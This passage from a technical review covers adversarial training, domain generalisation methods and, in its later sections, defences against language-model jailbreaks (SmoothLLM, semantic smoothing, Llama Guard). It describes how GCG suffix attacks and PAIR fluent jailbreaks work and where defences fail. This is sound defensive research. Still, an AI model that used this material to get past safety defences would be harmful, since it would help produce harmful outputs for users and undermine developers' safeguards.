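With ten steps, BETA-AT loses 0.2 points between its best and last checkpoints under either attack, while PGD training loses 6.5 points under 40-step PGD. At the last checkpoint, BETA-AT leads PGD training by 44.12% to 42.62% under APGD. The true lead is probably larger, because the PGD-trained network scored only 39.45% under 40-step PGD, and the lowest score is the best estimate of robust accuracy. Oddly, APGD is normally the stronger attack, but it left this network with the higher accuracy.

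Early stopping removes almost all of this advantage. The best checkpoints score 44.32% and 44.36% under APGD. BETA-AT's best checkpoint is 1.7 points more accurate on clean images, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. The training experiments cover only one architecture and one dataset, and the paper doesn't test networks trained with BETA-AT under AutoAttack.

Early stopping adds almost no computation, while BETA-AT needs one attack per wrong class. For CIFAR-10, that is nine times as many gradient steps as PGD training with the same number of steps per attack. For a dataset with 1,000 classes, it would be 999 times as many. Robey acknowledges in his dissertation that the method computes a perturbation for every class and discards all but one. He describes the extra computation as a tradeoff for reducing robust overfitting and testing robustness without heuristics.

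An appendix to the 2023 paper offers a smoother version that trains on all the perturbations, with more weight on those with larger margins. It replaces the largest margin with

$$\frac1\mu\ln\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\mu M_j},$$

where a larger $\mu$ gives a closer approximation. Robey and colleagues call this a lower bound on the largest margin, which would preserve the attacker's guarantee, but it is an upper bound. With two rivals at margins of $-0.2$ and $\mu=1$, the formula gives 0.49, a positive number for an image that the network classifies correctly. The attack on each class still maximises its own margin, so the error affects only the justification for the weights. The paper's results tables don't include this version.

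### Is the loss to blame for robust overfitting?

BETA-AT uses a different attacker's loss from PGD training, but it also makes nine attempts per image and uses far more computation on each image. Training with nine cross-entropy attacks per image, each from its own random start, would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra attempts. A two-class problem would be a cleaner test because the two objectives are identical there. If robust overfitting still occurred with a good attack, the choice of objective could not be the cause.

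Researchers have proposed many other causes of robust overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels, which put all the probability on a single class. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) argues that training and attack are in balance until the learning rate is cut, and that the cut lets the network memorise features that don't withstand attacks on new images. That explains the timing of the decline, and the paper reports that adjusting either side to restore the balance largely prevents it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) focuses on features that several classes share, and also shows that robust overfitting is much milder at $\varepsilon=2/255$ than at $8/255$. That result doesn't decide between the explanations, because a smaller radius also leaves less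 room for the two attackers to choose different perturbations.

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) compares two remedies for adversarial overfitting, one based on the theory that training images with large losses cause it and the other on the theory that images with small losses do. Both remedies reduce the overfitting, so a remedy's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The same caution applies to BETA-AT.

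Zhang and colleagues describe a 2022 explanation by Xiao and colleagues, in which taking a maximum over perturbations makes the training loss less smooth as a function of the network's parameters, and this adds a term to the bound on the gap between training and test performance. Balcan et al. (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, find a separate problem with the zero-sum game. They prove that if attacker and defender take turns giving their best response, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple model of the data. The game still has a unique equilibrium, where the classifier is robust, so the problem in that model is how training searches for a solution rather than the shared loss.

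*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests memorisation most directly. It divides the training images into those that a network can learn to classify robustly and those that it can't. Shuffling the labels of the second group made no visible difference to robust accuracy on test images, which rose and then declined just as it did with the correct labels. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled training images, so it must have memorised them. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of images from the first group badly damaged robustness on test images. The decline therefore seems to come from memorising images from which the network learns nothing useful. Training on cross-entropy attacks might encourage this more than training on margin attacks, which would reconcile the result with BETA-AT's flat curves. Repeating the label test with BETA-AT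 would show whether its networks memorise fewer of these images.

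## Learned variation and unseen domains

The perturbations considered so far are small changes to pixels. A snowstorm changes most pixels in a photograph of a stop sign by far more than 8/255, but the correct label stays the same. Images from a hospital that stains its tissue samples differently are also far from the originals in any norm. Between 2020 and 2022, the Penn researchers applied worst-case training, dual variables and quantiles to changes of this kind.

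### A generator in place of the norm ball

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replace the perturbed image $x+\delta$ with $G(x,\delta)$, where $G$ changes the weather, lighting or colour of an image and $\delta$ controls how:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

Setting $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$ gives ordinary adversarial training. For rotations, $\delta$ is an angle and $G$ has a simple formula. Nobody has a formula for snow, so the team learns $G$ from two collections of images, one with snow and one without. The images need no labels, and the collections need not show the same scenes. An existing network called MUNIT learns to split each image into a content code and a style code, and to rebuild it with a different style. The style code is $\delta$ and has only two to eight numbers,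 while a pixel perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

The paper gives three ways to search $\Delta$. One follows the gradient, like PGD. Another trains on several random choices of $\delta$. The third, model-based robust training (MRT), draws several random choices and keeps the one with the highest loss. As published, MRT compares the total loss of a batch instead of choosing separately for each image, which makes the search weak. If losses vary independently, keeping the highest-loss draw of ten for a batch of 64 images raises the average loss by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 1.5 when choosing separately for each image. MRT is therefore close to training on random draws, and the two methods score within 2.5 points of each other in all seven of the paper's tests with unlabelled images from the target condition.

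One experiment uses CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images with weather and other effects graded from 0 (none) to 5 (severe). The generator learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the MRT classifier trained on labelled images from level 0 only. The two baselines also had labelled images from level 2. Accuracy at level 5 was:

| Condition | Ordinary training | PGD training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
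| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

MRT's lead is much smaller in milder conditions. At level 3, MRT beats the better baseline by 1.5 points on snow and 0.1 on haze.

Robey and colleagues report that random sampling generally worked better than following the gradient, whereas the gradient works better for pixel perturbations. Because $\delta$ contains so few numbers, random draws can cover much of $\Delta$. But the gradient method did best in three of the seven tests just mentioned, so its disadvantage is less consistent than they suggest.

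### How good does the generator have to be?

A network trained this way learns to handle the snow that $G$ produces, which may differ from real snow. To test how much this matters, Robey and colleagues trained classifiers with copies of one generator saved at different stages of its training. The earliest copy produced random noise and gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training. Later copies gave steadily better classifiers. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees the generator will be realistic.

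A second test used generators learned from other datasets. On CURE-TSR signs in snow, ordinary training scored 52.0%. Training on random draws from a generator that had learned snow from CURE-TSR itself raised this to 74.5%. A generator that had learned snow from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, raised it to 62.2%, a little under half the gain. A generator learned from another dataset is therefore useful when no snowy images of the right kind exist, but much of the benefit comes from learning the actual shift.

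### Predictions that stay the same across hospitals

In domain generalisation, a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and then has to work on a domain it has never seen. The domains might be hospitals. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, assume that moving from one hospital to another changes an image $x$ into $G(x,e)$, where $e$ stands for the hospital, and doesn't change the relation between the underlying tissue and its label. They then require the same prediction before and after the change:

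$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\theta(x)=f_\theta(G(x,e))\ \text{ for almost every } x \text{ and every } e.$$

Like robust training with a separate bound for each image, this is a semi-infinite problem, with one constraint for every possible hospital. If the assumptions hold, the constraint does not in principle reduce accuracy, because the true label probabilities are also the same before and after the change.

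Exact equality is too strict for a neural network, so the team allows an average difference of up to $\gamma$ between the two predictions, measured by the KL divergence. The algorithm works like DALE, with $\gamma$ as the limit in place of $c$. It passes each training image through the learned generator with a random style code, and $\nu$ is the weight on the average difference. The theory uses a separate dual variable for each training domain, but the algorithm uses one for all of them.

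The paper's main theorem bounds the gap between the best value of the original problem and the value of the dual problem on the training data. The bound depends on $\gamma$, the richness of the network and the number of examples, but not on how many hospitals the data came from or how varied they were, so it guarantees much less about new hospitals than it appears to. Suppose all the training hospitals use the same stain. A network that is right on every image with that stain and wrong on every other image can still reach the best training value. The theorem compares only the values of the two problems, so it doesn't rule out such a network.

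The experiments gave these accuracies on unseen domains:

| Dataset | What the images show | Ordinary training | Model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Possibly cancerous cells | 73.3% | 94.8% |
| FMoW | Land seen from above | 51.3% | 52.3% |
| ColoredMNIST | Coloured digits | 36.7% | 68.5% |
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 83.0% | 85.6% |

Camelyon17 suits the method because its hospitals differ mainly in colour and staining, and the generator learned to vary both. Replacing the generator with standard changes to brightness, contrast or colour worked almost as well there. The gain on FMoW is only one point.

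Robey and colleagues acknowledge that ColoredMNIST violates the method's central assumption. Colour predicts the label in two of the dataset's domains, and the relation reverses in the third. The generator still helps because it turns red digits green, and a network that must give both versions the same label can't rely on colour.

This dataset also provides better evidence for adjusting $\nu$ than the DALE experiments. A version with $\nu$ fixed averaged 58.1%, ten points lower than the adaptive version. The whole difference comes from the reversed domain, where the fixed version scored 27.2% and the adaptive one 63.5%. Trying several fixed values would have made the comparison more convincing.

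### Doing well in most domains

Training for the worst possible hospital may sacrifice a lot of accuracy elsewhere to prepare for a hospital that hardly ever occurs. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat domains as random draws from a larger population and look for a model that does well in a share $\alpha$ of them:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb P_e\big[R_e(\theta)\le t\big]\ge\alpha.$$

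Here $R_e$ is the model's expected loss, or risk, in domain $e$. The smallest possible $t$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the risk. Probabilistic robustness similarly uses a quantile over perturbations of one image.

Suppose three models have the following risks in five equally likely hospitals:

| Model | Risk in each hospital | Average | 80% quantile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0.60 | **0.25** | 0.50 | 0.60 |
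| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.90 | 0.36 | **0.25** | 0.90 |
| C | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 | **0.45** |

Each criterion selects a different model. Model A has the lowest average because it is excellent in three hospitals, and Model C has the best worst case because it is mediocre in all five. Model B has the best 80% quantile because it does fairly well in four hospitals and badly only in the fifth.

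The training algorithm, EQRM, smooths the distribution of training risks before taking the quantile. It places a small bell curve around each risk and adds the curves up, so the resulting distribution extends beyond the worst risk seen in training. With few domains, this smoothing can change which option is preferred. Under one of the two standard rules the paper uses for the curves' width, the smoothed 80% quantiles in the example are about 0.56 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.43 for C. EQRM would prefer C, the worst-case choice, because B's one bad hospital widens all of its curves.

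Smoothing also lets the method reject a misleading feature that has lower error in every training domain. In the version of ColoredMNIST that Eastwood and colleagues use, colour gives the right label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, while shape gives it 75% of the time in both. A classifier based on colour has lower error on average (15% against 25%) and in the worst training domain (20% against 25%), but its error varies between domains. Fitting a normal distribution to its two error rates gives an estimated $\alpha$-quantile of $0.15+0.071z$, where $z$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of a standard normal variable. This exceeds 0.25, the error for shape, once $\alpha$ is above about 0.92, and the method then selects shape.

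In the test domain, colour predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time. EQRM scored 71.4% there after an initial period of ordinary training, and 53.4% without it. Ordinary training alone scored 27.9%, and a network trained on grey digits scored 72.1%. V-REx, an earlier method that is also designed to equalise risks across domains, scored 71.6%, about as well as EQRM with the initial training.

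### The case for ordinary training

Many published methods for domain generalisation were compared with weak baselines. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and reported results from 45,900 networks trained on seven datasets. Ordinary training on the pooled data, with a larger network and standard image augmentation, beat the best earlier published averages on all four datasets compared. On PACS, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method.

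That is also slightly higher than the 85.6% that Robey, Pappas and Hassani later described as the best known result on PACS. Their baseline for ordinary training scored 83.0%, with settings chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time. Eastwood and colleagues chose settings using held-out images from all the training domains, and their ordinary baseline scored 85.5%. The selection rule may therefore matter about as much as the training method on this dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings, since nobody can tune them on a domain they haven't seen.

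EQRM's advantage over ordinary training on DomainBed is also small. Averaged over five datasets, EQRM scored 64.1% and ordinary training scored 63.3%. CORAL, an older method that matches feature statistics across domains, scored 64.6%.

Eastwood and colleagues reply that average accuracy hides what happens in the worst domains, and that datasets with four to six domains are too small to show it. They therefore also tested EQRM on iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras and each camera is a domain. There are 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The risks on the test cameras were:

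| Training method | Average | Median | 90% quantile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

This is the best evidence for the method, but it doesn't fit the argument about averages, because EQRM also performs better on average. Training at a given $\alpha$ also doesn't reliably give the lowest risk at that quantile. For example, training at $\alpha=0.9$ gives a lower median risk than training at $\alpha=0.5$.

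The second large test, on molecules, fits the argument better. Ordinary training had the lowest average risk, 0.051, and EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ cut the worst risk from 16.04 to 7.16. Nearly all of that improvement is in the worst 1% of domains, since the 99% quantile fell only from 0.49 to 0.46. The domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, so a single molecule can determine the worst risk. The results for two rival methods repeat their iWildCam figures, apparently by mistake, so ordinary training is the most useful comparison.

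*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that special methods may struggle to beat ordinary training because adding a penalty for differences between domains can raise the training loss enough to hurt accuracy on both familiar and new domains. Its remedy reverses the constraint in the 2021 Penn method: training minimises the penalty while keeping the ordinary training loss at its optimum.

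### Are the training domains typical?

The share $\alpha$ is a probability of success only if the training and future domains are independent draws from the same population. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is rarely true in practice, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They also note that the iWildCam test cameras may be harder than the training ones. ColoredMNIST clearly violates the assumption, because colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain. EQRM succeeds there because the training domains happen to differ in how reliable colour is, which is also what changes in the test domain. If colour had been right 90% of the time in both training domains, training would not have led EQRM to reject it.

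They suggest instead choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data with the desired $\alpha$, and then deploying the model in all US hospitals. Random selection makes the assumption much more plausible, but verifying the result takes a fair number of hospitals. A finished model would have to meet its target in every one of 29 randomly chosen new hospitals before one could conclude with 95% confidence that it succeeds in at least 90% of US hospitals. If it were tested in only three and succeeded in all of them, the same confidence level would still allow for failure in up to 63%.

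Even a correct $\alpha$ is a proportion of hospitals, not patients, so a small clinic counts as much as a large teaching hospital. A hospital in the unlucky 10% also gets poor predictions every day, whereas random camera noise might spoil one image but not the next. A random sample of today's hospitals can't include a scanner that comes onto the market next year.

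## Random perturbation and voting against jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make language models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. One attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix of mostly meaningless characters that has this effect when added to a request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, report that GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2, two open models from 2023. They also found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut the success rate below 1% for some kinds of change. Their defence, SmoothLLM, exploits this brittleness.

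### Copies, noise and a vote

SmoothLLM handles each prompt in four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change a share $q$ of the characters in each.
2. Ask the model to answer every copy.
3. Let a judge label each answer as jailbroken or not, and take a majority vote. A tie counts as not jailbroken.
4. Return one of the answers that agree with the vote.

The defence can replace scattered characters (swaps), add new ones (insertions) or replace a run of neighbouring characters (a patch). The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defence doesn't detect whether there is a suffix or where it begins. The method needs no retraining, so it also works on models that outsiders can only query.

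For GCG, the judge checks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and labels any response without one as jailbroken. The vote therefore decides between refusing and answering. The model answers most copies of an ordinary question, so the vote comes out as "jailbroken" and the user receives one of those answers.

Step 4 is harder to justify if the judge recognises harmful content. When most of the answers are harmful, SmoothLLM returns a harmful one, although it could refuse.

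### What voting proves for images

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing, a method for image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, which returns the class that $f$ most often predicts when the image has random noise added:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big[f(x+\xi)=c\big],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

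Suppose there are two classes and $f$ is right on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who moves $x$ by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of copies with it. The share of correct copies falls most if the correct class fills a half-space and the attacker moves straight towards its boundary. Even then the share is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. This stays above one half, so $g$ remains correct, as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the certified radius is 0.64. Raising $p_A$ to 0.99 increases it to 1.16.

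The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to networks far too large for LipSDP. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible if $p_A$ is all that is known about $f$. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it by sampling. The certificate then holds with a high probability that the user chooses. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, those figures fell to 12% and 44%.

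### The guarantee for prompts

For SmoothLLM, let $p$ be the probability that one altered copy of a particular attack prompt fails to jailbreak the model. The copies are independent, so the number that fail follows a binomial distribution, and the defence succeeds if at least half of them do:

$$\mathbb P[\text{success}]=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\,p^t(1-p)^{N-t}.$$

With $p=0.8$ and nine copies, the probabilities of five, six, seven, eight and nine failed copies are 0.066, 0.176, 0.302, 0.302 and 0.134, which add up to 98%.

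Because ties favour the defence, an even number of copies works better than the next odd number. The defence succeeds 96% of the time with two copies and 90% with three. Voting makes the more likely outcome even likelier, so it also makes a weak defence weaker. If $p=0.4$, using nine copies reduces the chance of success from 40% to 27%.

To calculate $p$, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is $k$-unstable: the attack fails if at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change, and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and each copy selects $M$ for swapping. Then

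$$p=\sum_{i\ge k}h_i\,\beta_i,\qquad h_i=\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\binom{m_S}{i}\Big/\binom mM.$$

Here $h_i$ is the probability that exactly $i$ of the selected characters lie in the suffix. A random replacement can match the original character, so $\beta_i$ is the probability that at least $k$ of those $i$ characters change.

The published formula has $\binom Mi$ where it should have $\binom{m_S}i$. For example, if one character is selected at random from a four-character prompt whose last two characters are the suffix, it lies in the suffix with probability one half, but the published formula gives $h_1$ as one quarter. For long prompts, this error would make the guarantee almost worthless. The paper's plots show high success probabilities, so they presumably use the correct count.

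The average Llama 2 attack prompt in the paper has 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. At $q=10\%$, each copy selects 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If breaking the attack takes eight changes to the suffix, the corrected formula gives $p\approx0.8$, as in the nine-copy example. At $q=5\%$, each copy selects only eight characters, so all eight would have to be in the suffix and change. This happens less than 1% of the time, so the defence almost always fails. If five changes are enough to break the attack, $p$ at $q=5\%$ is about 0.51.

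Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every perturbation within a measured radius, whereas the SmoothLLM formula covers only suffixes that satisfy its $k$-instability assumption, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't. SmoothLLM also alters the harmful request along with the suffix, but the formula ignores changes to the request. Robey and colleagues call $k$-instability a simplifying assumption and use the formula mainly as a guide to choosing $N$ and $q$.

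### Attack success and cost

With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies, which require one extra query, reduced it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack from the same groups. It uses one language model to write fluent prompts that jailbreak another. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench with $N=10$ and $q=5\%$. The perplexity filter, a simpler defence, rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability.

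| Model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, perplexity filter | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, no defence | GCG, perplexity filter | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% | 58% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

SmoothLLM does no better than the filter against GCG, even though it needs ten answers to every prompt and the filter doesn't. It does better than the filter against PAIR, but half of the PAIR attacks that succeed on undefended GPT-4 still succeed. The paper's main chart makes SmoothLLM look better partly because it shows the best result for each model over many combinations of $N$ and $q$.

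GCG uses about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while SmoothLLM rarely uses more than 20 per prompt. Robey and colleagues describe this as an advantage of five to six orders of magnitude, although the ratio here is four to five. The comparison also overstates the defence's advantage, because an attacker can reuse a successful suffix, while the developer must generate $N$ answers to every prompt, including harmless ones. The extra waiting time is small. On Vicuna, going from two copies to ten raised the time per prompt from about 3.5 to 4.2 seconds.

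Altering characters also makes the models less accurate on ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, 20 copies with 5% patches lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Swaps lowered them to 64.3% and 66.1%. The paper describes the losses on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen as particularly small, but Vicuna's OpenBookQA score fell from 33.1% to between 23% and 26% at $q=5\%$, about what guessing achieves with four options. On ToxiGen, both undefended models scored only about 52% on a two-way choice, so they had little accuracy to lose.

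A variant of SmoothLLM largely avoids this drawback by sometimes answering the original prompt instead of an altered copy. As published, it does so when the vote is "not jailbroken". That can't be right, because an attack whose altered copies all fail would then reach the model intact. The reported results make sense if the model answers the original prompt only when it answers every altered copy, and otherwise the user gets a refusal. With this variant, accuracy on an instruction-following test matched that of the undefended model, and PAIR's success rate on Vicuna was 43%.

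### Attacks that fade gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the $k$-character assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found no sharp threshold. Attack success fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, they fitted

$$\text{success rate after } k \text{ changes}\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

They therefore use the weaker assumption that after $k$ or more changes the attack still succeeds with probability at most $r$ (written $\varepsilon$ in their paper). The formula for $p$ then gains a factor of $1-r$. It becomes a lower bound, because fewer than $k$ changes may also stop an attack.

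In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts $r=0.05$. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changes, so $k=6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 swaps, $p$ is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula two would give 99.5%.

That number is too optimistic because it treats an average over many attacks as if it applied to each one. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every change and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate on a single copy is 5%, but voting cannot reduce it, since the same 5% of suffixes succeed on every copy. The binomial formula would be correct only if every suffix had the same 5% chance on each copy. Similarly, an average failure rate over a set of images does not distinguish a few images that always fail from many that each fail occasionally.

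The fitted curve levels off at 1.3% instead of going to zero, which suggests that this matters. For patches, it levels off at 4.3%. Some of these cases may be mistakes by the judge. Robey and colleagues found that when too many characters changed, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak because the reply contained no refusal phrase. But if some suffixes still work after being altered, more copies won't stop them. A guarantee for a particular attack needs many altered copies of it, which a developer can't collect for attacks that don't exist yet.

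### Attacks in fluent language

A fluent jailbreak may wrap the request in a story or a role for the model to play. A few misspellings leave the story understandable, so there may be no small number $k$ of character changes that makes the attack fail. SmoothLLM's results on PAIR already showed this weakness.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the copies and the vote but replaces character noise with rewriting. The model itself paraphrases, summarises or translates the prompt, corrects its spelling, or changes it in one of three other ways. Summarising can remove the fictional setting that a PAIR prompt relies on, while correcting the spelling barely changes a harmless question. A small network therefore learns which rewrites to use for each prompt. Its training reward gives fixed, equal weights to refusing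 attacks and to answering ordinary prompts correctly.

On Vicuna, they measured these attack success rates and scores on ordinary tasks:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | PAIR, run against the defence | Instruction following | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| SmoothLLM, patches | 8% | 54% | 54% | 52% | 29.2% | 70.1% |
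| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Learned choice of rewrites | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

The first three columns use prompts written for the undefended model. AutoDAN is an attack that refines handwritten jailbreaks. Each rate comes from 50 harmful requests, so differences of a few points mean little.

Using a trained network to choose the rewrites greatly reduces the loss of performance on ordinary tasks and stops more of the fluent attacks. The network was trained on prompts from GCG, PAIR and the instruction-following test, though not the ones used for evaluation, so the results on AutoDAN and AlpacaEval are better evidence that it generalises. Llama 2 still performed much worse with the learned version, scoring 31.1% on instruction following compared with 44.7% without a defence.

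Both defences look weaker when the attack targets them directly. The learned rewrites stop 80% of the PAIR prompts written for the undefended model, but lower the success rate of direct attacks only from 76% to 34%. Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas also co-wrote the semantic smoothing paper, so these tests are not independent.

In the original paper, Robey and colleagues report that GCG suffixes optimised against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. They used a stand-in because GCG needs gradients, and SmoothLLM's sampling and voting are not differentiable. This result offers limited reassurance because PAIR can attack language models without gradients, as Square Attack does with image classifiers.

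*Breaking the Assumptions*, an independent audit from August 2026 by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, reported less favourable results, even though its attacks were not adapted to the defences. It tested six defences on open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources. SmoothLLM's character noise raised attack success. This is consistent with the voting formula, since a majority vote helps the attacker whenever $p$ is below one half, but noise might also make a model less likely to recognise a harmful request.

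Pratap and colleagues conclude that semantic smoothing's premise fails on these prompts too, because a rewrite that keeps a prompt's meaning also keeps any harm that lies in that meaning. The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials.

### Beside trained classifiers

The main alternative is a classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts or answers. Llama Guard is one example, and Robey and colleagues already used it as the judge in their PAIR experiments. A developer with a reliable judge can check one answer and block it if it is harmful, which takes far less computation than generating ten answers.

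Such classifiers also miss many attacks. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak defences, reports results for Llama Guard defending the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 against nine sets of attacks. When Llama Guard checked the prompts, it let 70% of the jailbreaks through on average, but the model refused many of these, so 23% of all the jailbreaks succeeded. When it checked the answers, 22.5% succeeded. On the hardest set, more than 90% succeeded either way.

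Recent work on trained classifiers doesn't always use SmoothLLM as a baseline. *SelfGrader* (2026) compares a new detector with Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, WildGuard and several other methods, including a perplexity filter, but doesn't list SmoothLLM. One paper's choice of baselines is weak evidence about the whole field, and Pratap and colleagues still included SmoothLLM in their audit. But their results and the earlier PAIR tests give little reason to rely on character noise as the main defence against fluent attacks. Character noise remains useful against suffixes like those from GCG, though a perplexity filter also catches these with less computation.

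### What came from the vision work

Robey and colleagues write that randomised smoothing motivated SmoothLLM and influenced its formal definition. They note that in their setting the model generates text instead of choosing a class, the threat is a jailbreak instead of a misclassified image, and the noise consists of random characters instead of Gaussian values. The closest earlier method they name, published by Anton Xue, Rajeev Alur and Eric Wong in 2023, randomly drops parts of the input to make explanations of a model's predictions more stable. Xue had also worked on Chordal-LipSDP, but the 2023 method comes from the smoothing literature, not from the work on Lipschitz bounds.

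Kolter, who co-wrote the 2019 smoothing paper, sat on Robey's dissertation committee, as did Wong.

SmoothLLM makes less use of the groups' own robustness theory. The paper cites their exact trade-off analyses as evidence that robustness often lowers ordinary performance, and cites the constrained-learning paper when predicting that stronger jailbreaks will make this trade-off worse. The defence has no dual variable and no limit on clean loss. Its developers choose $N$ and $q$ by trying different values.

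Probabilistic robustness seems more closely related to SmoothLLM. It also samples random perturbations and compares the share of failures with a tolerance $\rho$, and SmoothLLM's vote is formally the same test with $\rho=1/2$. But the SmoothLLM paper doesn't cite the 2022 paper on probabilistic robustness, and the dissertation puts the two in separate parts, so the similarity isn't evidence that one led to the other.

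Probabilistic robustness uses random noise in place of an attacker, whereas in smoothing the defender adds noise to an input the attacker has already chosen.

The mathematics overlaps in one place. For a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise has a typical length of about $55\sigma$. If a two-class model is right on 99% of the noisy copies, the vote is safe against any attack of length up to $2.33\sigma$, or 4.2% of the noise's length. In the earlier Gaussian model, a 1% tolerance in 3,072 dimensions also gave protection up to 4.2% of the full radius. Both figures come from measuring random noise along the direction perpendicular to a flat boundary.

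## Safety tuning of language models as constrained optimisation

SmoothLLM defends a language model during use without changing the model itself. Developers also make models safer through further training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. A model trained only to be helpful may also help with harmful requests. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, therefore uses separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm.

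Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, which is the model before this tuning. Let $r$ be the helpfulness reward and $g$ a safety score that is higher for safer answers. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[g]\ge b.$$

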